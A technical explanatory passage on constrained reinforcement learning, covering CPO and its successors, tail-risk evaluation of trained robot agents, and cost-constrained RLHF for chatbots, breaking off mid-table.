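D_KL(π′‖π)[s] = Σ_a π′(a|s) log(π′(a|s) / π(a|s))

This is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Its average over the visited states must not exceed a small number δ, usually 0.01. The policies that satisfy this limit form the *trust region*. If the robot faced the same two-way choice in every state, a δ of 0.01 would let its probability of crossing rise from 50% to about 57% in one update. But because the limit applies to an average, the probability could rise from 50% to 100% in a state that accounts for only 1% of visits.

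Without the cost condition, this is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that CPO extends.

### Linearisation and the line search

A neural network has too many weights for an exact search of the trust region. CPO therefore approximates. Let x be the change in the network's weights, g and b the gradients of predicted return and cost, and H a matrix that describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. The problem becomes:

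maximise g·x, subject to J_C(π) + b·x ≤ d and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

With one budget, this problem has an exact solution. The step points along H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν weights cost against reward, as λ does. CPO computes ν from scratch at each update, whereas the multiplier method adjusts the previous value of λ. Inverting H would take too long, so CPO computes H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations iteratively.

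Suppose a policy has two weights, with g = (30, 40), b = (0, 100), H the identity matrix, δ = 0.01 and a budget of 25. Raising the second weight increases both return and cost, while the first weight affects only the return.

| Current cost | Change in weights | ν | Predicted change in return | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.085, 0.113) | 0 | +7.1 | 21.3 |
| 15 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | +7.0 | 25 |
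| 25 | (0.141, 0) | 0.4 | +4.2 | 25 |
| 35 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | −1.0 | 25 |
| 50 | (0, −0.141) | none | −5.7 | 35.9 |

When the current policy's cost is 10, the budget has no effect on the update. At 25, the agent can improve only in ways that leave cost unchanged. At 50, no policy in the trust region is within budget, so the algorithm takes a recovery step, which uses the whole trust region to lower cost.

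Because the linear approximation may be wrong, CPO then does a *backtracking line search*. It tries the full step, recalculates the KL divergence and the predicted cost from the batch, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. This catches errors from the linear approximation but not errors in the batch, because the search uses the same data.

### How far one update can overrun

The new policy can exceed the budget even when the advantages and the search are exact, because its cost is predicted using the states the old policy visits. Achiam and colleagues bound the prediction error by tracing how a change in actions affects cost.

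The *total variation distance* between two policies in a state is half the sum of the differences between their action probabilities. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that it is at most √(D_KL/2), so its average over the trust region is at most √(δ/2). Different actions lead to different states, and these differences build up over time. Achiam and colleagues prove that the discounted shares of time the two policies spend in each state differ, in total, by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance. Finally, let ε be the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. Each unit of difference in the time shares then changes the predicted cost by at most ε/(1 − γ). Multiplying the three factors gives

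J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the last term is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, the term is about 5,600 and the maximum possible cost is 200. At γ = 0.99, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the term to fall to 1.

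The bound shows that the overrun shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller, and that errors do not accumulate across updates, since each update measures the cost anew and applies the budget d again. But it gives no useful limit on the overrun at the step sizes people use, and it assumes exact advantages. It also does not cover recovery steps, which start from policies too far over budget to return in one update.

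Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the budget. If the starting policy is feasible, this update would keep every later policy feasible. They did not use it, because it would allow only tiny steps when the discount factor is close to 1.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns a reward of 10 for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged ant and, in Circle only, a humanoid. Budgets ranged from 0.1 for the point mass in Gather, which allows an average of one bomb every ten episodes, to 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle. The team trained five agents per method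 in the point-mass tasks and ten in the others.

CPO was compared mainly with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier that used the same trust region. CPO brought cost almost straight to the limit and held it there, while the multiplier often over- or undercorrected. In Circle, the ant's cost under the multiplier was close to the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and cost jumped. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its return. Fixed penalties did worse. In Circle, the ant incurred very large costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn reward with a penalty of 5.

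In every test task except Gather with the point mass, CPO's training added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This gave the robot some warning before a violation and built in a safety margin. The published comparison of methods uses this enlarged cost. Without the addition, CPO still came close to meeting the true budget, though usually not as close.

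### The Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, ran CPO on the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym and got a very different result. They used a budget of 25 and trained three times on each task. Each run lasted 10 million steps for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for Doggo. The table gives return and budget overrun as fractions of plain PPO's.

| Method | All 18 tasks: return, overrun | Point tasks: return, overrun | Doggo tasks: return, overrun |
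|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78, 0.59 | 1.01, 0.35 | 0.55, 1.07 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33, 0.02 | 0.57, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.02 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24, 0.03 | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.00, 0.02 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's overrun, and with Doggo it went further over budget than PPO did. Both multiplier methods roughly kept to the budget. CPO's higher returns don't make up for its overruns, since Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the budget below any agent that keeps it. But on the Doggo tasks, the multiplier methods kept to the budget because they learned almost nothing, so no method solved those tasks.

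TRPO with a multiplier is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of trust region as CPO and differs mainly in how it handles cost. Ray and colleagues tuned all the methods by hand and warn that none of the results shows a method at its best. But the gap in overruns is too large and consistent for tuning alone to explain. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes Safety Gym as the benchmark that exposed CPO's limits and prompted work on PID control of the multiplier.

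### Why the predictions fail

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than the original ones. They also left out the learned warning of unsafe states, which had given CPO a margin for error. Several features of the method make such errors serious.

CPO's cost estimates are noisy. A batch of 30,000 steps, which Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car, contains only 30 episodes. With the standard deviation of 30 from the earlier examples, the standard error is over a fifth of the budget. CPO also searches for the highest return among policies that appear to be within budget, so it tends to pick policies whose cost the batch underestimates. In the original experiments, one choice of settings for estimating the cost advantages exaggerated the cost gradient on the more complex robots. CPO then overestimated how much each step would reduce cost, and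 took unsafe steps.

CPO also keeps no running total of past overruns. Suppose each new policy's cost is 5 higher than predicted. The program measures a cost of 30, chooses a policy with a predicted cost of 25, gets 30 again, and can repeat this indefinitely. A multiplier would correct this error because it would keep rising until the measured cost came down to 25.

Another weakness, which Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) point out in *Embedding Safety into RL*, is that the budget affects the update only when the policy is already close to it. In the two-weight example, an agent with a cost of 10 takes the same step it would take without a budget, which raises its predicted cost by 11. It therefore approaches the limit in full-sized steps, and a small prediction error takes it over.

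### Projecting back onto the budget

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, a method meant to improve on the recovery step, which ignores reward until the agent is nearly back within budget. Each PCPO update starts with an ordinary TRPO step, which ignores cost. If the resulting policy's predicted cost is above the budget, PCPO then moves to the closest policy predicted to meet it, measuring distance by either KL divergence or the change in the network's weights.

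In the two-weight example with a cost of 50, the reward step is (0.085, 0.113), and the projection changes it to (0.085, −0.25). The predicted cost falls to 25 in one update, compared with 35.9 for CPO. But the update's KL divergence is three and a half times the limit, so the prediction is less reliable. For the same reason, PCPO's worst-case bound gets looser the further the current policy is over budget. Projection also gives up some return when the policy is feasible. At a cost of 25, PCPO's step is (0.085, 0), with a predicted gain of 2.5, compared with 4.2 for CPO.

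Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic tasks. In one traffic task, the agent controlled the lights on a grid of roads and had to avoid leaving any light red for more than seven seconds in a row. They report that, on average across the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward. Projection by KL divergence gave steadier returns, while projection by weights kept closer to the constraint.

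The set-up probably favoured PCPO. All methods used a δ of 0.0001, a hundredth of the original value, which makes CPO's recovery steps ten times smaller. In the two-weight example, CPO would then reduce the cost by only 1.4 units per update. PCPO's projection has no such limit, so it can still return to the budget at once.

### Building the budget into the trust region

Milosevic and colleagues changed the shape of the trust region instead. Their method, C-TRPO, replaces the KL limit with

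D_KL + β·B ≤ δ

where B measures how much the update would change the policy's cost, relative to its *margin*, the unspent part of the budget. With m for the margin and a for the predicted rise in cost, their version of B is

B = (m − a) log((m − a)/m) + a

B is infinite when a is greater than m, so the trust region excludes every policy whose predicted cost is over budget. For small changes, B is about a²/(2m), so one update can raise cost by at most about √(2mδ/β). When the margin m shrinks to a quarter of its size, the largest permitted rise halves. The agent therefore approaches the budget more and more slowly, moving mostly in directions that leave cost unchanged. As β approaches zero, the update converges to CPO's.

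If the program could calculate the exact divergence, an agent that started within budget would never exceed it. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version with infinitely small steps, the policy converges to the best feasible one. A fixed barrier penalty in the objective would leave the policy short of that optimum. In practice, estimation errors push some policies over budget, and C-TRPO then minimises cost, as CPO does. It returns to pursuing reward only once cost has fallen to 80% of the budget (20 out of 25), so that the agent does not stay near the limit.

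Experiments on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks compared C-TRPO with nine other methods, with five runs each. Averaged over tasks, C-TRPO's final cost was within budget, unlike CPO's, and its return was close to that of the best methods. Its strong violation, the sum of all overruns during training, was well below that of the other high-return methods. Both the reshaped trust region and the delay in resuming reward maximization contributed to the lower violation. The return began to fall as β was raised above 1.

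### Results from 2026

Belouadah and colleagues, whose comparison of multiplier methods was described earlier, also tested constrained policy optimization methods. They ran all methods in the same software library, with a budget of 25 and five runs per task.

| Task | PPO with a multiplier: return, cost | CPO: return, cost | C-TRPO: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,056, 19.6 | 3,043, 18.0 |
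| Humanoid velocity | 6,415, 25.5 | 6,213, 18.3 | 5,451, 15.9 |
| Hopper velocity | 607, 22.6 | 1,639, 28.1 | 1,597, 23.2 |
| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 22.6, 26.9 | 19.3, 24.8 |
| PointButton | 9.1, 24.1 | 7.0, 25.0 | 6.5, 28.9 |
| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 26.7, 27.4 | 23.1, 28.3 |
| CarButton | 0.52, 25.8 | 0.85, 33.3 | 0.65, 34.8 |

CPO did much better here than in 2019, staying within budget or going over by no more than about 3 units on most of these tasks. C-TRPO stayed within budget on all five velocity tasks in the study but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, by up to 10 units. Milosevic and colleagues' average over tasks may have hidden a similar pattern, because low costs on velocity tasks can offset overruns on navigation tasks. The split also fits the method's reliance on cost estimates, because a runner's speed changes gradually with its policy, whereas a small change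 of course can determine whether a navigating robot enters a hazard.

PCPO earned the lowest return of the three trust-region methods. On the ant task, it earned 1,729, little more than half of CPO's return, at nearly the same cost. On PointGoal, it earned 19.8 and still exceeded the budget, with a cost of 27.1.

### When to choose this family

For most designers, a multiplier is the better starting point. It is simpler and has performed at least as well on navigation tasks. It also needs less computation because it avoids the conjugate gradient calculations and the line search. And it can work with algorithms that learn from stored experience, whereas CPO and its relatives need a fresh batch from the current policy for each update.

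A trust-region method is worth considering when overruns during training do real harm, the agent can start from a policy already within budget, and its cost changes smoothly enough to predict. The velocity tasks meet these conditions, and C-TRPO is the most promising choice for them. The designer also doesn't have to tune a multiplier with these methods. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves CPO's step unchanged, because ν grows tenfold too. If the designer lowers the budget partway through training, the next update uses the new budget.

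A designer can also combine the two families by using a trust region to keep policy updates small and a multiplier to control cost, as Ray and colleagues did with TRPO. All these methods control only the average cost. The next section examines the highest-cost episodes, including CPO's.

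## Checking how a trained agent spends its budget

Tetteh and Fleming trained CPO agents on PointGoal1 and ran them on new episodes. The agents' average cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but in the costliest tenth of episodes it was 139. To find such a problem before deployment, a designer has to look at how cost varies between episodes, when and where it occurs, and what reward the agent gets for it.

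### The cost of the worst episodes

The usual measure is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. With C for an episode's total cost,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes stay at or below. To estimate it for the worst 10%, one runs 100 episodes, sorts them by cost and averages the top ten.

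The policy from the first section has 90 episodes at cost 0 and ten at cost 100. Its mean cost is 10, but its CVaR over its ten worst episodes is 100. A policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode has the same mean but a CVaR of 10. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier responds the same way to both policies.

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy *tail-safe* if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes (the CVaR) is within the budget. At most one episode in ten can then exceed the budget. This test is stricter than checking the average over all episodes, but weaker than a per-episode constraint.

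Because cost is never negative, this CVaR can't be more than ten times the mean. The ratio of the two also shows how concentrated the cost is. For the CPO agents, the worst tenth of episodes contributed 13.9 of the average cost of 19, or 73% of all cost.

### Running the evaluation

The designer should freeze the policy and run it for at least 100 episodes that were not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. The policy should choose actions the same way it will in deployment. Tetteh and Fleming always used the network's mean action in testing. Agents normally sample around the mean during training, so such a test measures a slightly different policy from the one that training constrained.

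If the program logs the state, reward and undiscounted cost at every step, the designer can calculate all of the following from one set of runs:

| Measurement | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of each episode | Add up the step costs and plot every total | Bad episodes offset by good ones |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | Average the largest tenth of the totals | How severe the bad episodes are |
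| Timing | Plot cumulative cost against the step number | Costs saved up for the end, or incurred at the start |
| Place | Map the states in which violations occur | A few hazards that account for most of the cost |
| Longest run | Find the most violations in a row in each episode | An agent that gets stuck in a hazard |
| Reward | Compare the reward around violations with the reward elsewhere | Cost that brings the agent nothing |

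An evaluation needs at least 100 episodes. If a robot parks in a hazard for one whole episode in forty, 8% of 100-episode evaluations would include no such episode, as would 60% of 20-episode ones. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses 20 episodes per policy, so its "worst 5%" is a single episode. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that, under some assumptions, the relative variance of a CVaR estimate from N episodes is proportional to 1/(αN), so measuring the worst 2% as precisely as the worst 10% takes five times as many episodes.

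### Standard methods on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard methods with a cost budget of 25, running each trained agent for 100 episodes. The methods were CPO; FOCOPS, a related method that avoids CPO's second-order calculations; and multiplier versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience). The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

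| Method | Task | Agents | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% | Share of cost in worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO with a multiplier | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
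| TRPO with a multiplier | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| SAC with a multiplier | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The 18.2 figure comes from a single agent. Only PointGoal1 has results for all five methods.

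Most of these agents also failed the ordinary test, since only CPO's mean cost was within budget. The three methods with high returns on PointGoal1 did about as well as plain PPO (a return of 26 at a cost of 48), so the constraint seems to have had little effect on them. One likely reason is that Tetteh and Fleming trained for a million steps, a tenth of what Ray and colleagues used for the same robot. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, PPO with a multiplier reached a cost of 22 and twice the return. The table is therefore weak evidence about the cost of a well-trained agent's worst episodes.

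The clearest cases of a safe average cost with an unsafe tail are CPO on PointGoal1 and two results on PointPush1. The PointPush1 results had mean costs of 8 and 20 and CVaRs of 76 and 204, with nearly all the cost in the worst tenth of episodes. But the returns in the three cases were 2.9, 0.0 and −0.1, so the agents had hardly learned the tasks. Hou and colleagues found the same mismatch in 18 of 175 trained policies, across seven methods and five tasks. They used an artificial cost designed to produce rare high-cost events, which combined a small penalty for large actions with an occasional spike.

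### Tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1, and two of them on PointButton1 as well, in 38 training runs. The first let the agent pursue reward only in states where a learned function predicted it could still avoid violations. The second gave the agent its remaining budget as an input, following Sootla and colleagues. The third adjusted the multiplier according to either the highest cost in the last ten training episodes or their mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The fourth estimated the whole distribution of future cost for each action and penalised its upper part.

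All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1, where it often rose, and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Each configuration was run only once, but none of the measured policies came close to being tail-safe.

The velocity tasks gave very different results. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, combines estimates of the cost distribution with exploration that favours promising but uncertain actions. On HalfCheetah, it had a return of 2,868 and no violations in any test episode. It was tail-safe in every run on the ant and hopper tasks, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, a two-legged walker.

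OQ-SAC's special features weren't essential. A version that penalised only the average cost was also tail-safe on both tasks where it was tested, and its return on the hopper was higher (1,246 versus 877). SAC with a multiplier was tail-safe on the ant task, with a slightly higher return than OQ-SAC. Training with a lower budget also worked in some cases. With a budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, SAC with a multiplier produced tail-safe policies on HalfCheetah and the hopper, though with one run per setting. These results give some support to the stricter training budget that Spoor and colleagues suggested but did not test.

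Tetteh and Fleming argue that a tail is controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. A runner can stay just below the speed threshold and still earn a good return. OQ-SAC kept 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes within budget. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were within budget, though some of those had a high return.

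To test this within one task, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return of those episodes | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397 |

The tail grew with the number of hazards, except for the agent with two hazards, which failed to learn the task. Each row was a single run and none was tail-safe, so the experiment doesn't show where control becomes possible. Tetteh and Fleming also acknowledge that the tail was controllable in all of the velocity tasks and none of the navigation tasks. Any other difference between the two groups could explain the result equally well.

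A result from the year before suggests that an agent can meet a budget in navigation without its return collapsing. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested ORAC, the method from which Tetteh and Fleming adapted OQ-SAC. Their version of PointGoal1 had episodes of 400 steps and a budget of 10, which allows the same 2.5% of steps in violation. SAC with a multiplier had a return of 35.1 and an average cost of 31.0 in its worst quarter of episodes. ORAC cut that cost to 10.0 with a return of 32.8. However, the agents trained for five times as long as Tetteh and Fleming's, on a simulator with larger time steps, and the worst quarter is a milder test than the worst tenth.

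### Training against the tail

Methods that constrain the tail have to estimate it from few examples, because most training episodes fall outside it. Older methods avoided the problem by assuming a shape for the distribution. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, treat the total cost as Gaussian, so that for the worst 10%

CVaR ≈ mean + 1.755 × standard deviation

They limit this quantity inside a trust region like CPO's and report meeting their CVaR limits in every experiment, including one with a real wheeled robot. But episode costs are often far from Gaussian. The policy with ten episodes at cost 100 has a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives a CVaR of 63 when the true value is 100. Tangri and Calliess found that a Gaussian with the right mean and variance understated the chance of exceeding the budget by a factor of 30,000 on one task and two million on another.

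Their own method, Canary, uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. To keep the chance of a budget overrun at or below ε, it requires a mean cost μ within the budget and a standard deviation σ that satisfies

σ² (1/ε − 1) ≤ (d − μ)²

For ε = 0.02, the standard deviation may be at most a seventh of the gap between the mean and the budget. With a budget of 25 and a mean of 11, it may be at most 2. In 30 runs on each of three tasks, Canary met the 2% limit in 87% to 100% of runs, at least as often as any competitor. But this safety greatly reduced the return. On a navigation task modelled on PointGoal1, Canary's return was 4.0, compared with 69.0 for unconstrained PPO.

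In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fit a curve from extreme value theory to the episodes that cost more than average. They use the curve to estimate how far a bad episode's cost exceeds the average, then add that excess to the predicted cost before comparing the total with the budget. The safety margin therefore widens as the tail of the cost distribution grows. They report fewer budget overruns during training than with the other methods they tested, at a competitive return.

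*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable, rather than estimating the tail directly. The agent learns to earn reward while the two are close, and only to reduce cost when they diverge. The comparison treats every cost above the budget as equal to the budget, so an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000. The designer should still measure the CVaR afterwards, because the comparison responds to how often overruns occur and not to their size.

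Hou and colleagues train five separate cost estimators and penalise actions on which the estimators disagree, since disagreement can indicate too little data. The penalty disappears whenever the Lagrange multiplier is zero, so it gives no protection when the average cost is well within budget. On their ant task, the multiplier was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates.

Yang, Jin and colleagues let a policy under a CVaR limit respond to the cost so far by giving it the rank of that cost among the costs the agent has typically accumulated on reaching the same state. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also constrains CVaR, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main benchmark results give only mean costs. Training with a tail constraint doesn't remove the need to measure the tail of episode costs afterwards, especially because many of these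 methods constrain an estimate of discounted future cost rather than the total cost of complete episodes.

### Violations in a row

The total cost also does not show how long the agent stays in danger at a time. Eckel and colleagues describe two paths with similar total costs, where the longest unbroken run of violations is eight steps on one and three on the other.

Their measure of these runs, described earlier as *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), uses only the highest value from each batch of episodes. Comparing methods therefore requires care, because some collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and others only one, and the maximum over 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value from a single episode. For a finished policy, it is simpler to record the longest run in every test episode and average the longest tenth of these.

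SAC with a multiplier and WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which constrains CVaR, can be compared fairly on PointGoal1 because both use one episode per batch. At the end of training, SAC had a return of 25.7 and a cost of 57, while WCSAC had a lower cost of 42 but a return of −5.1. In the last third of training, the longest runs of consecutive steps with a cost covered about 10% of an episode with SAC and 34% with WCSAC. The WCSAC agents spent up to a third of an episode inside a hazard without making progress towards the goal, which can't be seen from the total cost alone.

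### Do violations follow the reward?

In theory, an optimal agent under a binding average budget commits violations where it gains the most reward per unit of cost. Evidence from trained agents supports part of this prediction.

McCarthy and colleagues' experiment with a small maze is the closest thing to a controlled test of how an agent spends its budget. A short route to the goal passes a guard post and costs 2 if the guard is absent or 20 if the guard is present, which the agent can't see in advance. A longer route gives less reward and always costs 4. The short route costs 4.7 on average with a guard in 15% of episodes and 3.8 with a guard in 10%, both within the budget of 5. SAC with a multiplier took the short route in all ten runs at each setting. When McCarthy and colleagues instead constrained the worst 5% of episodes, ORAC learned the long route in all ten runs at the 15% setting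 and eight of ten at the 10% setting. WCSAC learned it in only six and three runs, and could get stuck without taking either route.

The agents with an average budget behaved as the theory predicts, accepting a rare cost of 20 for a shorter trip. But the experiment doesn't test the ranking by reward per unit of cost, because both routes fit within the budget and an optimal agent therefore takes the one with more reward.

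Eckel and colleagues published maps of the states that agents visited in a task where the reward increases towards the centre of a forbidden circle. The agents that went straight through the forbidden region were trained with TRPO and a multiplier, and their violations lay on the way to the reward. But those agents were far over budget, so their map can't show which violations they would keep if they had to stay within it.

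In Tetteh and Fleming's experiment with different numbers of hazards, the averages imply that over-budget episodes had returns of about 27, 27 and 26 with one, four and eight hazards, no better than the episodes within budget. With 16 hazards, the over-budget episodes earned about 10 and the others 4.9. Because each episode has its own layout, the first three results don't settle whether extra cost brought extra reward. On a floor where hazards block most routes, the robot may have had to cross them to earn what it would have earned on a clearer floor at no cost.

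They also plotted cumulative cost over 40 episodes for one OQ-SAC policy per task. In the costliest navigation episodes, violations built up over much of the episode. The robot may have cut across a hazard on every trip to the goal, which would earn a high return, or it may have steered badly or got stuck, which would earn little.

For PointGoal2, poor control seems more likely. OQ-SAC's average return there was 4.6, and its worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 358, which means violations on more than a third of the steps in those episodes. SAC with a multiplier had a return of −0.2 and a CVaR of 475, and a robot that stood still on a clear patch of floor would have earned as much without incurring any cost. An agent that incurs cost deliberately should also incur less when cost carries a heavier penalty, but when the constraint was tightened, these agents lost reward and still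 committed violations. Neither argument is conclusive, because a short training run could leave an agent bad at both earning reward and avoiding hazards.

### Moving the reward

A designer can separate the two explanations by changing where the reward is and leaving the hazards alone. For a navigation robot that senses the goal's position, this requires no retraining:

1. Generate 100 layouts in which a hazard lies between the robot and the goal.
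2. Copy each layout and move the goal to the robot's side of the hazard, at the same distance from the robot.
3. Run the trained policy on both versions from the same starting state, and count the episodes in which the robot enters that hazard.

If the robot enters the hazard in 40 of the original layouts and in 6 of the altered ones, most of those violations depended on the position of the goal. If it enters the hazard in 35 of the altered layouts, it is doing so for some other reason, such as poor steering.

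A large drop doesn't prove that the agent accepts the cost to gain reward. A clumsy robot that tries to go around the hazard may clip its edge on the way to the goal, and will stop doing so once the goal is elsewhere. To rule this out, the designer can vary how much reward the robot loses by going around, for example by adding walls that lengthen the detour but leave the hazard and the direct route unchanged. A robot that trades cost for reward should go around when the detour is short and cross when it is long, whereas a clumsy robot has no reason to cross more often when the detour is longer. If the robot that trades cost for reward is close to optimal, it should also switch at about the same reward per unit of cost at every hazard, since a single budget implies one rate for trading cost against reward.

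In a simulator, the designer can measure that ratio directly. The program saves the state just before a violation and continues from it twice, once with the trained policy and once with a safe detour before the policy takes over again. The differences between the two runs, averaged over many repeats, show how much return and total cost the violation added.

If the check shows that the agent is trading cost for reward, a lower budget or a higher cost for the worst hazards will change which violations it accepts. If the agent lacks the control to avoid violations, a lower budget may only reduce the return, as in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation runs. The designer should then try longer training, better sensors or a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

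## Applying cost budgets to language models

A chatbot should refuse harmful requests, but one that refuses every doubtful request is of little use. Since 2023, researchers have treated this trade-off as a CMDP, with helpfulness as the reward, harm as the cost and a limit on average harm. In the robot tasks, a safe step has zero cost. In a chatbot, a very safe answer can have a negative cost, which allows unsafe answers elsewhere without exceeding the limit.

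### Two scores for each answer

Developers often finish training a chatbot with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that this network scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness.

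The rankings train two networks. A *reward model* gives a helpfulness score R(x, y) to answer y for prompt x, and a *cost model* gives a harm score C(x, y). Both learn from the same formula, which for harm is

probability that people find y more harmful than y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(x, y) − C(x, y′)))

Rankings depend only on the difference between two scores, so they can't determine which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones. The crowdworkers therefore also checked each answer against 14 categories of harm. Training then set the threshold at zero by pushing the scores of unsafe answers above it and those of safe answers below it.

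In CMDP terms, an episode is one answer, and each step adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. The reward and cost come after the last token. Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as a rule for every answer, C(x, y) ≤ 0. Because training can't easily guarantee that for everything a chatbot might write, they replace it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

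where E is the average over prompts and answers. (Their d is a safety margin, so the cost budget is −d.) With no margin, the average harm score must be zero or less. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in the robot tasks.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds. From the second round, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. None of the seven fixed weights on cost that the team tested, from 0.01 to 100, balanced the two goals as well as the multiplier did. The new prompts and labels in each round probably account for part of the improvement. The experiments covered only single questions, not longer conversations.

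### How a safe answer offsets an unsafe one

Suppose a chatbot's answers to two prompts score −10 and +5 for harm. The second answer is unsafe, but the chatbot satisfies a constraint on the average score, which is −2.5. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and call the effect *safety compensation*.

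In the robot tasks, the cost is never negative, so a given average limits how many episodes can be bad. Signed scores remove that limit because safe answers can offset unsafe ones. If every safe answer scores −10 and every unsafe one +5, two-thirds of the answers can be unsafe while the average is zero. If safe answers score −20 instead, four-fifths can be unsafe.

Negative scores also weaken the training signal. Lowering one answer's score from −10 to −15 reduces the average as much as lowering another's from +5 to 0, but only the second change makes an unsafe answer safe.

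### Counting only positive cost

The remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, *rectified policy optimization* (RePO), treats every negative score as zero:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − λ·E[max(C(x, y), 0)]

After each batch, RePO raises the penalty weight λ in proportion to the average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum, and never lowers it. In the two-prompt example, the average positive cost is 2.5, so with a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.25, whereas an ordinary multiplier would fall by 0.25. Every answer in the batch trains the chatbot to be more helpful, and unsafe answers also train it to be less harmful.

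The experiments started from Alpaca-7B and from Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model that the team had first trained to follow instructions. The change in helpfulness is measured on the reward model's scale.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
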